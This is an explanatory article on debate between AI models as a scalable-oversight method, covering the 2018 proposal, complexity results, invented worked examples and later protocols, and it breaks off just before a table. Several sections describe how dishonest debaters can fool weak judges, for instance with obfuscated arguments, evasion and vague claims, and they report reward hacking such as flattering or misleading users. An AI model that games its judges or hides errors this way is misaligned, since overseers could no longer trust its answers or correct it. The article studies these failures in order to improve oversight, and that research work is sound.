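# Debate between AI models as an oversight method, and whether more turns improve answers on hard problems

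## The oversight problem and how a debate is set up

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot reliably check on their own. Two models argue over an answer in front of a judge, who may be a person or a less capable model, and the judge decides which side is right. Developers can use the verdict to train the models or to decide whether to accept the answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei worked out the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Researchers have since tried it on reading comprehension, mathematics, code and logic puzzles, with mixed results. It is especially unclear how much the back-and-forth helps. A judge who has read an answer and one good criticism of it may already know most of what a longer argument would bring out, and the rest may only confuse the judge.

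### The oversight problem

Most software companies ask a second engineer to read a change before it enters the shared code, and AI has made this harder to keep up. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the changes people submitted at Meta roughly doubled in length within a year (up 105.9%). The number of changes per developer rose by 51%, with AI agents behind more than 80% of that rise, while the share reviewed within 24 hours fell. Meta now lets an automated pipeline approve many of the safer changes, so people review the riskier ones, which are the hardest to judge. Having another model review the code may not be enough. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Murphy-Hill (2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and found no link between using AI for review and having less trouble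 keeping up, though this could be because the most overloaded teams turned to AI review first.

Volume is only part of the difficulty. Suppose an agent submits several thousand lines of code that change how a company's servers check passwords, and all the tests pass. A reviewer with a free week could read every line and still not know whether some rare sequence of requests would let someone log in without the right password.

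In mathematics, software can do part of the checking. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the AI proof from November 2026 runs to some 60,000 pages. People find it close to unreadable, but it is known to be correct because the proof-checking language Lean verifies each step. El Louadi (2026) points out in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* that a checker settles whether the steps follow, but experts still have to settle whether the formal statement means what the original question meant. One of the ten machine-checked results OpenAI published in August 2026 was still in dispute on that point four weeks later. Research plans and legal opinions have no such checker.

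A reviewer's blind spots do more damage in training, because the model learns from them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs, developers usually train a second model to predict those ratings, and the first model learns by trial and error to produce whatever scores well. The ratings are expensive, and developers typically collect them in advance, so they become outdated as the model changes. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human raters with a model judge, which is cheaper and easy to extend to new tasks. But a model judge also makes systematic errors, and the model in training learns to collect reward by exploiting them instead of doing the task. This is called reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, give flattery, bragging and misleading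 the user as typical results.

Irving and colleagues rank tasks by how hard they are to supervise. A robot arm can learn to pick up a block by imitating a person. Few people could demonstrate a backflip, but almost anyone can recognise a good one and reward it. With the password code, a person may be unable to write or grade the answer. A second model can help by pointing out flaws, but its criticisms may be wrong. Researchers call the search for supervision that still works in such cases "scalable oversight".

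### The 2018 proposal

The proposal turns that regress into a zero-sum game. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and names the winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The agents can be copies of the same network, which trains by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did at Go. Using copies also keeps the agents evenly matched, which is necessary because a much stronger debater might get away with lies that its opponent could not expose.

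The judge's verdict determines each debater's reward. Kenton and colleagues ask a model judge for its verdict eight times. If six of the eight votes favour the first debater, it gets a reward of 0.75 and its opponent gets 0.25. Training then makes the debaters more likely to produce the kind of argument that won. This procedure doesn't require anyone to know the true answer, but it relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Where the claim holds, honesty should be the winning strategy. Irving and colleagues support this hope with an analogy from complexity theory, but say that whether the claim holds in any given setting is an empirical question.

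Once training is over, the debate can stop as soon as the agents have stated their answers, because the arguments serve to train the model and users need only the answer. Human time is the main constraint on training, and the 2018 paper suggests that a model trained to predict human verdicts could judge most debates. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) analyses how much human judgement debate requires. The debaters can guess what a person would say at each point, so only the judge's own queries need a real person. If the number of those queries stays bounded, the debaters' computations can grow without requiring more human judgement.

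When OpenAI announced its paper *AI safety via debate* (2018), the researchers acknowledged the proposal's limits. They described debate as a source of training signal for complex goals, but said there was no guarantee that it would lead to correct statements. They added that agents trained to debate use more computation than agents trained to answer directly, and that people might be poor judges, either because they lack the ability or because they believe what they want to believe.

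### A debate in four turns

In an invented example, an office calendar has to refuse any booking that overlaps an existing booking of the same room. One model, the proposer, writes a rule that refuses a new booking if its start or end falls inside an existing one. A second copy of the model acts as critic. The judge is the office manager, who does not program. She is what the field calls a weak judge, someone less able at the task than the debaters.

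The proposer opens by claiming that the rule catches every clash, since a booking that overlaps another must begin or end inside it. The critic responds with an example in which the room is taken from 10:00 to 11:00 and somebody asks for 9:00 to 12:00. Neither 9:00 nor 12:00 falls inside the existing booking, so the rule misses the clash. In a rebuttal, the proposer agrees but says this case can never arise, because the booking form allows one hour at most. The manager knows the form has this limit. In its last turn, the critic gives another example, in which the room is taken from 10:15 to 10:45 and somebody asks for 10:00 to 11:00. Both bookings are within the limit and they overlap, but the rule misses the clash. After comparing the four times, the manager rejects the proposer's answer, and the critic receives the reward.

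She never had to read the code or think of the awkward case herself. But her opinion would probably have changed with every speech, from accept to reject, back to accept, and then to reject again. She would have reached the correct verdict if the debate had stopped after two or four turns, but not after three. If the critic had not had a second example, she would have abandoned a correct verdict because of the proposer's rebuttal, even though the rebuttal was true.

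Each speech in such an exchange is a turn, and one turn from each side makes a round, so the calendar debate had four turns and two rounds. Any turn after the first answer and the first critique is a rebuttal. In published work, "three turns" can mean three speeches in all or three from each debater.

### What experimenters vary

In the original game, the debaters choose what to argue for, and both may defend the same answer. Irving and colleagues counted this as a safety feature because no agent is rewarded for following an instruction to defend a falsehood. Many later experiments instead assign one debater to the right answer and one to the wrong one. Sam Bowman defends that choice in his talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. When an audience member asked why debate should not look more like peer review, where authors argue for what they believe, Bowman replied that peer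 review works because we trust people to mean what they argue. A model's motives may be alien, so he thinks a criminal trial is the closer comparison. Assigning sides is somewhat artificial, however. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, note that developers have trained current models to be honest, which may handicap a debater that has to lie. They therefore also study "open debate", in which one debater defends the answer it would have given anyway and the other must oppose it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, also let the critic agree with the proposer, so both can win or both can lose.

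Debaters can speak simultaneously or take turns. In a simultaneous round, each debater sees only the earlier rounds. In an alternating round, the second speaker has read the first speaker's argument and also gets the last word. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose simultaneous speech because earlier work had suggested that judges favour whoever speaks second. Each of their debaters gets three turns of at most 100 words. Length varies a good deal in other studies. The training experiments of Kenton and colleagues compare formats with one, two and three speeches in total: a solution alone, a solution with one critique, and a solution with a critique and a rebuttal.

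The judge's disadvantage also takes different forms. In a hidden-text setting, the debaters can read a source, typically a long story, but the judge sees only the passages they quote. The debaters' extra knowledge stands in for superior ability, so this setting is easy to create with models that aren't actually more capable than the judge. In a visible-problem setting, such as the password code, the judge sees everything the debaters see and lacks only their skill. If a debater helps by quoting the decisive passage from a hidden text, that doesn't show it could help a reviewer who can already read everything.

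Finally, debate can be used in training or only at test time, when a finished model argues over an answer and the judge accepts or rejects it. Test-time experiments take far less compute and make up most of the literature. Kenton and colleagues (2024) note that the theoretical case for accurate supervision through debate applies only to debaters that have already trained against the judge. A rebuttal that changes no verdicts at test time might still change what a model learns over thousands of training steps, so a null result at test time doesn't settle whether debate helps in training.

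### Group discussion is a different procedure

Many papers use "debate" to mean something else. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure in which several copies of a model answer a question independently, then each reads the others' answers and revises its own. This repeats until the copies agree or a vote decides the answer. In one example, the copies calculate the total number of gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy first answers 225 and another answers 595. After reading the second copy's solution, the first changes its answer to 560, having corrected the number of rubies but not the number of emeralds. A round later it reaches the correct answer, 595.

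In group discussion, the models vote on the answer themselves instead of leaving it to a separate judge, and none of them is assigned to attack an answer or rewarded for winning. It therefore goes wrong when copies of a model reinforce a mistake they share, or when a copy that was right gives way to the majority, whereas judged debate goes wrong when the judge believes the wrong speaker. Evidence that extra rounds help or hurt in one procedure does not carry over to the other, and the word "debate" on its own is best kept for the version with a judge.

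### Comparison conditions and measures

A debate result means little without a baseline. The simplest is the judge answering the question alone, with no help. Experiments that hide a text from the judge can run this baseline twice, without the text and with it, to get a floor and an approximate ceiling. When the judge's task is to grade a proposed answer, a closer baseline is a judge who sees the problem and the answer but no arguments about it. Carro and colleagues ask each judge for an opinion before and after the debate and compare the two.

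Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced the other standard baseline, consultancy, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. A single model argues for an answer without an opponent, and the judge can usually ask it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares this to the everyday situation of deciding whether to accept what one model has told you. Experimenters often assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues (2024) intend this as a worst case of training on human feedback, and they concede that it makes consultancy easy to beat. In open consultancy the model argues for its own answer, so if debate beats that baseline, the result is better evidence of the value of having a critic.

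Three measures recur. Proposer accuracy is how often the proposer's answer is correct, regardless of the verdict. Judge accuracy is how often the judge's verdict is correct. A false positive is a verdict that accepts a wrong answer, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong answers accepted. The invented counts below, each for 100 problems, show how much these measures can differ.

| Situation | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Proposer accuracy | Judge accuracy | False positive rate | MCC |
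|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 60% | 80% | 25% | 0.58 |
| Better proposer, lenient judge | 76 | 4 | 12 | 8 | 80% | 84% | 60% | 0.43 |
| Same better proposer, harsh critic added | 58 | 22 | 2 | 18 | 80% | 76% | 10% | 0.51 |
| Proposer that has learned to fool the judge | 48 | 2 | 40 | 10 | 50% | 58% | 80% | 0.25 |

With the better proposer, judge accuracy rises from 80% to 84% because there are fewer errors to miss, even though the judge has become much worse at spotting them. A judge who accepted every answer would score 80% on those problems. The harsh critic lowers judge accuracy by eight points but cuts the false positive rate from 60% to 10%. Which judge is better depends on the use. Elasky and colleagues argue that false positives matter more in training, because they teach a model that flawed reasoning is rewarded, while rejecting a good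 answer only withholds a reward.

The lenient judge and the fooled judge each accept 88 of 100 answers, so the average reward is the same in both cases, even though the proposer is right on 80 problems in one and 50 in the other. A developer who could see only the reward could not tell the two cases apart.

A judge who favors the more common verdict can have high accuracy without judging well, so some researchers report other scores. The last column gives the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which Kenton and colleagues use to track reward hacking. If a and b are the right answers accepted and rejected, and c and d the wrong answers accepted and rejected, it equals (ad − bc) / √((a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)). A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Elasky and colleagues use macro-F1, which averages separate scores for right and wrong answers so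 that a judge cannot do well by neglecting the rarer kind. Experiments with two assigned answers mostly avoid the problem, since each side is right half the time and guessing gives 50% accuracy, but they have no proposer accuracy to report because the experimenter, not the model, chose the answers.

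## Why an exchange of several turns should help a weak judge

The case for a debate of several turns comes from board games. Someone who barely plays Go cannot tell whether a professional's move is good, because that depends on every possible sequence of replies, but they can watch two strong players finish the game from that position and count the score. Irving and colleagues apply this to arguments. All the points and counterpoints on a question form a tree, which is far too large to show anyone. A debate follows one path down the tree to a claim the judge can check. If both debaters always make their best move, the result at the end of that path is the right answer for the whole tree.

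Their example is a choice of vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. As in the calendar debate, each reply could reverse the verdict, so the debate should end only when the losing debater has nothing left to say that would change it, even if the judge feels sure earlier. Alice also can't switch to Hawaii halfway through, because she would be conceding that Bali beats Alaska. This keeps debates short, since the debaters only have to settle one line of argument. Irving and colleagues add that the method isn't working if each new statement still reverses the judge's opinion at the end of the debate, which experimenters can measure.

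Unlike most questions, Go has rules that decide who has won. According to *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), few problems come in the form of a two-player game. To use debate on the others, someone has to turn the question into a game that a weak judge can score.

### What each added turn makes possible

To work out what turns add, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, a common rough standard for practical computing. The program's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. The debaters have unlimited computing power. The table uses an invented delivery company to show which questions such a judge can settle as the debaters make more statements.

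| Statements | A question the judge can settle | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does this delivery plan reach every customer on time? | P |
| 1 | Is there any plan that does? | NP |
| 2 | Is there a plan that still does, whichever tenth of the roads floods? | Σ₂P |
| 3 | Is there a plan that drivers can repair with one set of changes, whichever tenth of the roads floods? | Σ₃P |
| A number that grows with the question | Can the company keep delivering through a long season of alternating floods and repairs? | PSPACE |

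If the debaters make no statements, the judge has to work out the answer alone, and the problems it can solve this way form the class P. If one debater makes a single statement, it can propose a solution that the judge only has to check. This extends the judge's reach to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check once found, and the backflip example fits this level.

In the second statement, an opponent names the roads that flood, and the judge checks the first debater's plan against that flood alone. There may be more possible floods than anyone could list, but if the plan survives the worst one a perfect opponent can find, it survives them all. In symbols, the answer is yes when ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning there is a plan x such that, for every flood y, the judge H accepts. A third statement adds another "there is", and so on. Each added statement gives a class of questions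 that contains the earlier classes, and most complexity theorists believe each class is strictly larger than the one before.

Irving and colleagues show that if the number of turns can grow as a polynomial in the size of the question, then for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play gives the right answer. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving it takes exponential time.

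The judge in this theorem is a program designed for the problem, whereas a developer has to take human judges as they are. Irving and colleagues expect debate to work for judges above some threshold of ability, but they leave open whether people are above it.

### A dispute over a 1,024-step calculation

An invented calculation shows how several turns can make up for a judge's weakness. It starts from 3617 and applies one rule 1,024 times: multiply by 3, add 7, and keep the last four digits. An honest debater says the result is 9457, and a dishonest one says 9947. The judge has time to apply the rule once, but not 1,024 times.

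The judge asks both debaters for the value after 512 steps. If they agree on it, the error must be in a later step, and otherwise it must be in the first 512. Either way, the judge can set aside half the calculation and ask about the midpoint of the rest.

| Round | Step asked about | Honest debater | Dishonest debater | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 7137 | 7137 | 512 |
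| 2 | 768 | 7697 | 9387 | 256 |
| 3 | 640 | 0017 | 3307 | 128 |
| 4 | 576 | 0977 | 0977 | 64 |
| 5 | 608 | 0097 | 0097 | 32 |
| 6 | 624 | 5457 | 5947 | 16 |
| 7 | 616 | 9377 | 9467 | 8 |
| 8 | 612 | 8137 | 8137 | 4 |
| 9 | 614 | 3261 | 3271 | 2 |
| 10 | 613 | 4418 | 4418 | 1 |

After ten rounds, the debaters agree that the value after step 613 is 4418 but disagree about the next one. The judge works out 3 × 4418 + 7 = 13,261, keeps the last four digits, 3261, and rules for the honest debater. The dishonest debater could not have avoided this by answering differently, because its values start out right and end up wrong, and the halving always finds a step where they go wrong. Doubling the length of the calculation adds one round, so a million steps would take 20 rounds. Irving and colleagues describe a version in which one debater supplies all the midpoints and the other picks the half that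 contains the lie.

The judge benefits once the dispute is small enough to check. After five rounds, 32 steps remain in dispute, and a judge who can't work through 32 steps is still guessing. An experiment that adds only one or two rebuttals to a long argument may therefore find no gain, even if a longer debate would have settled the matter.

The example makes several assumptions:

- Both debaters can state every intermediate value. If neither knows the value after 512 steps, the judge cannot tell which half to keep. Many arguments in ordinary language have no obvious midpoint.
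- The judge is right about single steps. A low average error rate isn't enough, because a dishonest debater who knows where the judge goes wrong can put the lie there.
- Both debaters play optimally. If the honest debater slips and gives 7138 at the first midpoint, the dispute moves to the first half, and the honest debater loses despite having the right final answer.

The calculation also involves no randomness. Irving and colleagues warn that in a simulation with random events, a dishonest debater could choose the events so that every step looks plausible even though the outcome is extremely unlikely.

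### The 2018 digit experiment

Language models could not yet hold a useful debate in 2018, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on pictures from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole picture, but the judge, a small neural network, saw only the pixels they revealed. The judge had learned to recognise digits from a few bright pixels chosen at random. One debater named the true digit and the other a false one. They took turns revealing one bright pixel at a time until four or six were visible, and the judge picked the likelier of the two digits.

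Neither debater could lie about a pixel, but the dishonest one could choose pixels that gave a false impression. A search program played both sides, trying 10,000 continuations before each move with unlimited access to the judge. The dishonest side argued for each of the nine wrong digits on every picture, and it won the picture if any one of those attempts succeeded.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest side wins, no false digit named in advance | Honest side wins, false digit named in advance |
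|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Making the dishonest side commit to one digit mattered more than making the debate longer. With four pixels, commitment added 25.5 points. With commitment, another round (two more pixels) added 3.7 points, though this comparison is rough because each length had its own judge. Part of the improvement over random pixels came from an easier task, since the judge in the committed debates chose between two digits instead of ten. As in a hidden-text setting, the debaters' only advantage over the judge was knowing more, so the experiment shows the value of well-chosen evidence but does not show whether argument helps.

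### When the honest debater has limited computing power

It is risky to assume that real models have unlimited computing power, because an honest model will lose if defending the truth takes exponentially more work than defending a lie. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras therefore require the honest debater to win with little more work than the calculation itself takes, on the order of T log T operations for T steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. They also require the number of human judgements to stay bounded. They prove that debate can meet both conditions for any calculation that a person could have checked in full, given enough time. Their example is a long legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions and a full expert reading for every training example would be too expensive.

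One of their protocols uses halving, as in the dispute above. Another lets the judge cross-examine separate copies of a debater that cannot coordinate their answers. One debater writes out the entire calculation, the other names one place where it goes wrong, and the judge checks only that place. An answer and a single critique replace the ten rounds. So even in theory, many turns are unnecessary if the reasoning is written out in full and the critic can find the mistake. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports a similar pattern in tests on code and logic, where the critic's first message provided most of the benefit. In theory, later turns matter more when the full reasoning would be too long to write down.

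Human judgement also varies from person to person, so the paper includes a protocol that allows for this. Suppose a model is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and it leaves one out as flawed. It must estimate what share of people would agree, say three quarters. If the opponent objects to the estimate, the judge asks human raters about that study alone, and the model wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters. The honest side wins at least three times in five, and repeating the debate makes that more likely.

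The number of human judgements this protocol needs grows with K², where K measures how strongly small shifts in human judgement affect the final answer. With the constants in the published protocol, the number is about 20 million even when K is 1, so the theorem describes how the number grows but is little guide to how many judgements would be needed in practice. The debaters must also predict human judgements very accurately, and the paper leaves open what happens when those judgements are wrong.

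### How much the judge has to read

A small number of judgements could still require a lot of reading. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines "debate query complexity" as the smallest total number of bits of the question and transcript that a judge must look at to reach the right verdict whenever the honest debater plays well.

Suppose the calculation is a circuit of 1,024 logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs, which takes 10 bits because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The judge reads those 10 bits and three of Alice's (the gate's output and its two inputs), 13 in total. In general, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits for a circuit of s gates.

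The judge can delegate its own checking in the same way, by having Alice write out the check and Bob point to a mistake in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that, for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge needs to read grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If the answer depends on every bit of an input of length n, the judge must read at least log₂(n) bits. Letting the judge choose at random what to read lowers this minimum by at most about three bits.

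For an input of a million bits, the paper estimates that the judge needs to read around 20 bits, which is close to the minimum. If checking the debate takes a circuit with a trillion gates, the same formula gives only 43 bits. These figures count only what the judge reads, so the debate itself may still be long. They also assume debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never misreads a gate. A person looking at one line of a dispute about a company's accounts would need far more context to understand it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list tests with real language models as an open problem.

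### Debaters that know the same things

These results do not account for what the debaters have learned. *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight* (Young, 2026) focuses on this, and its conclusion seems to rule out any benefit from debate between copies of one model.

Young represents possible answers as points in a space with many dimensions. What a model knows determines which directions in that space it can use, and the judge scores an answer by how far it extends in one preferred direction. Let K be the best score the stronger model can reach alone, and let η be the length of the part of the preferred direction that only the other model can supply. By Pythagoras' theorem the two together can reach √(K² + η²), so the gain from debate is

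Δ = √(K² + η²) − K.

If K is 0.8, the gain is about 0.006 when η is 0.1 and 0.2 when η is 0.6. The 2018 proposal suggests debate between copies of one network, but these have identical knowledge, so in Young's model η and the gain are both zero and a single model trained with RLAIF does just as well.

In this model, the number of useful rounds is also limited, because each round passes on at most one direction. Two versions of the same base model should therefore soon run out of new information to exchange, while models trained on different data could benefit from more rounds. If the reward for winning is too large, debaters may withhold information and stall the exchange.

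Young assumes that the judge scores every answer perfectly, which limits how far the result applies to oversight. With a perfect judge, a debate can only combine what the debaters know. Irving and colleagues proposed debate for judges who cannot score the answers. In the 1,024-step dispute, both debaters can do the same arithmetic, yet their exchange lets a judge who would otherwise have to guess reach the right verdict. Kenton and colleagues train against a fallible model judge, which also falls outside Young's assumptions. Young's result does suggest that copies of a model won't correct an error they share, since neither has the knowledge to point it out.

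### Whether lying is harder than refuting a lie

The hope that honesty will win depends on the 2018 claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In the 1,024-step dispute, the honest debater can calculate exactly where the error is. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) studies a harder case, in which the critic knows some of the evidence must be false but has to search for the false part.

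In their example, Alice defends a statistical assumption by saying that most papers in the field, two thirds of them, support it. If she is wrong about the majority, at most half the papers support it, so she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, which is at least a quarter of those she cites in support. If Bob checks one of the cited papers at random, he has at least a one-in-four chance of catching her, and ten such checks would all miss less than 6% of the time. If Alice instead claims that 50 papers out of 99 support her, one misdescribed paper is enough to overturn the majority, and Bob may have to check all 50 to find it.

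Under the rules that Li and colleagues propose, Bob can win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, so she has to choose one that tolerates some error. If Bob has a one-in-four chance of following a lie at each level of a dispute five levels deep, he has one chance in 4⁵ = 1,024 of following it to the bottom, and may still need about a thousand attempts to refute her. That is far fewer than the 9.5 billion claims he would have to search at the bottom of a tree with 99 branches at each level. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box. So the 2018 claim holds only for some arguments, and it fails worst for obfuscated arguments, in which neither side can find the flawed step. Prover-estimator debate, an earlier protocol, avoids obfuscated arguments for the same class of problems, but with weaker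 guarantees.

A judge can also replace the opponent by doing its work, but according to *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026), it must then make all the queries the opponent would have made as well as its own. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) look for a method that takes less work, because they doubt that developers can count on having two equally able models, one of them truthful. In a classic theorem, a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time judge of the answer to any PSPACE problem, but the proof fails when some steps depend on human judgement. Chen and colleagues recover a version of the theorem for calculations whose result would stay the same if a small share of the human answers were wrong, since the judge can then spot-check a few of those answers. The 2/3 majority meets this condition but the 50 out of 99 does not, so some of the arguments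 that are easiest to refute in a debate may not need a second debater.

Even where an honest winning strategy exists, the models still have to learn it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters that see the judge's verdicts but not its standards. In the worst case, the opponent loses whatever it says, so an opponent that plans for that case has no reason to object. If the proposer starts with a wrong answer and a weak argument, the opponent may let both pass, and the proposer then repeats them forever. Penalising the opponent only for losses it could have avoided solves this case. In another case in the paper, opposed debaters can still give the wrong answer half the time, while cooperating ones make at most one mistake.

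They also find that learning is very sensitive to errors by the judge. For some problems where learning takes d mistakes with a perfect judge, k wrong verdicts raise the total to the order of d × k. These are worst cases, and actual training may go better.

Experiments on persuasion give only indirect evidence about the 2018 claim, because convincing someone of a truth is a different task from exposing a lie. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that persuaders did better with true claims than with false ones only in conversation, and only when the listeners were already confident in their view. In one experiment this advantage was significant for human persuaders but not for language models. People arguing for the truth did about as well when they had first got the question wrong themselves (57%) as when they had got it right (55%), so an honest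 debater may not have to believe its side. However, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) reports that models persuade better when they argue for what they already believe, which favours the truth only when their beliefs are correct.

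## When a false argument is too long for anyone to find the error

The honest debater won the 1,024-step dispute because it could calculate the true value at every midpoint, so it always knew which half contained the error. The human debaters in Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) lacked that kind of knowledge. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could find the error. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument and had no fix for it. A later sketch of a safety case for debate depends on finding one.

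### Debates about physics problems

The debaters argued over physics problems, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string, in front of judges hired online. The first judges gave poor verdicts, partly because they paid too little attention. Barnes and Christiano then accepted only people who got all five questions on a critical-reasoning test right and at least one easy physics problem wrong. These judges could follow an argument but probably couldn't solve the harder problems under debate.

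At first, dishonest debaters used simpler tricks. Some steered the discussion away from their weak points, so the researchers made each side list its claims and continued the debate from one of them. Others made vague statements and decided later what they meant. In debates between models, the opponent could question a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement, so the answer couldn't be adjusted to suit later arguments. In debates between people, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered instead. These rules dealt with evasion and ambiguity, but obfuscated arguments still worked.

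These arguments are also easy to build. To defend a false answer F, a debater picks a related statement A that has an even chance of being true, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these claims is false: the first if A is false, the second if A is true. The debater then splits each claim in two by the same method. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, exactly one of which is false, and each has less than a 1% chance of being the false one. The debater doesn't need to know where the error is, or even that F is false. In the physics debates, the statements also had to sound like something an honest debater would say.

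Barnes and Christiano give a simpler example from number theory. A standard test shows that the very large number RSA-2048 is not prime, but the test doesn't find its factors. A dishonest debater can pick a number X and claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but anyone who could reliably tell which one could also factor RSA-2048. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this argument would fool a judge, since the honest debater could explain that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. In the physics problems, they found no such obvious difference between honest and dishonest arguments.

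### One false step in a hundred

Suppose Alice defends a wrong answer with an argument of 100 steps, all of which must be true. One step is false, nobody knows which, and each looks 99% likely to be true. Her opponent, Bob, knows from other evidence that the answer is wrong. If he challenges a step at random, he exposes the error 1% of the time. In the other 99% of debates, the judge sees him attack a true statement.

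The judge might do better by considering the argument as a whole. If the judge is 99% sure of each of 100 independent steps, the chance that all of them hold is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the judge should doubt the conclusion even if every step is convincing. Bob knows that one step is false, but he cannot prove that to the judge. But the same reasoning counts against honest arguments. If Alice's answer is right and all 100 steps are true, a dishonest Bob can still say that each has a 1% chance of being wrong and that he can't tell which one is, so the judge hears the same exchange in both debates. To be 90% confident in a conclusion that depends on 100 independent steps, the judge would have to be about 99.9% sure of each.

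The midpoint strategy fails here because Bob can't tell which half contains the error. It is as likely to be in steps 1 to 50 as in steps 51 to 100, so he has to guess, and the same is true at every later split. After six or seven guesses he reaches a single step, which has only a 1 in 100 chance of being the false one. Extra rounds narrow the dispute without giving him any information about where the error is.

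Training also has very little to learn from in these debates, because the false argument wins almost as often as the true one. With a perfect judge of single steps, the false argument wins 99% of debates and the true one wins all of them. If the judge wrongly rejects 2% of true steps, the false argument wins about 97% and the true one about 98%. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can confirm an argument only if random checks would find a flaw in it. The argument has to be short compared with the computation available for training, or robust enough that it would take many errors to invalidate it.

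Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by having one debater write out every step in a form a person could judge, so that the critic can check them all. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that this may be impractical because a model may have learned shortcuts that answer a question in a few steps, while an argument a person could check might be as long as the model's entire training data. Expanding a shortcut only when the critic challenges it would require the critic to know which one to challenge. The post suggests letting the critic set related problems, constructed so that it knows the answers, to test whether the first debater can solve problems of that kind. This works only in some cases.

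### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) make Alice the prover and Bob the estimator. Bob's job is easier because he only has to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true, not find the flaw. The first preprint had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. The rules below come from the corrected version of July 2026.

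1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they go together. He can say, for example, that exactly one is false and that it is equally likely to be any of them.
4. A trusted random draw marks each subclaim true or false according to Bob's probabilities, and a fixed rule, such as "all must hold" or "a majority must hold", then determines whether the claim above them comes out true. This tests whether Bob's new probabilities fit his earlier one.
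5. Alice picks a subclaim, and the debate continues on that subclaim with Bob's probability for it.
6. When the debate reaches a claim simple enough for a person, a human judge decides whether it is true.

In each round, Alice's payoff is

rᵏ × a × (v − p),

where p is Bob's probability for the current claim and v is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it doesn't. The value of a is +1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The round number k counts down to 0 and r is less than 1, so the stakes rise as the debate goes on and are highest when the human decides. Alice also receives a small opening reward, r to the power d + 1, if a random draw from Bob's first probability matches her answer. Here d is the number of times the argument splits.

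The rules set r to 1/ρ, where ρ (rho) measures how fragile an argument may be. A split is ρ-stable if small errors about the subclaims cannot add up to a large error about the main claim. More exactly, if Bob's probability for every subclaim is within ε of the truth, the chance that the main claim comes out wrong is at most ρ × ε.

Suppose Alice claims that most of 12 papers support some method, and eight of them do. To deny the claim, Bob has to treat at least two of the eight as unsupportive, which puts his probabilities for the eight off by a quarter on average, so ρ is 4. In the 100-step argument, an error of just one percentage point on each step can leave him certain of the wrong conclusion, so ρ is 100.

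The table applies the published payoffs to these two invented arguments, with one split and ρ set to 4.

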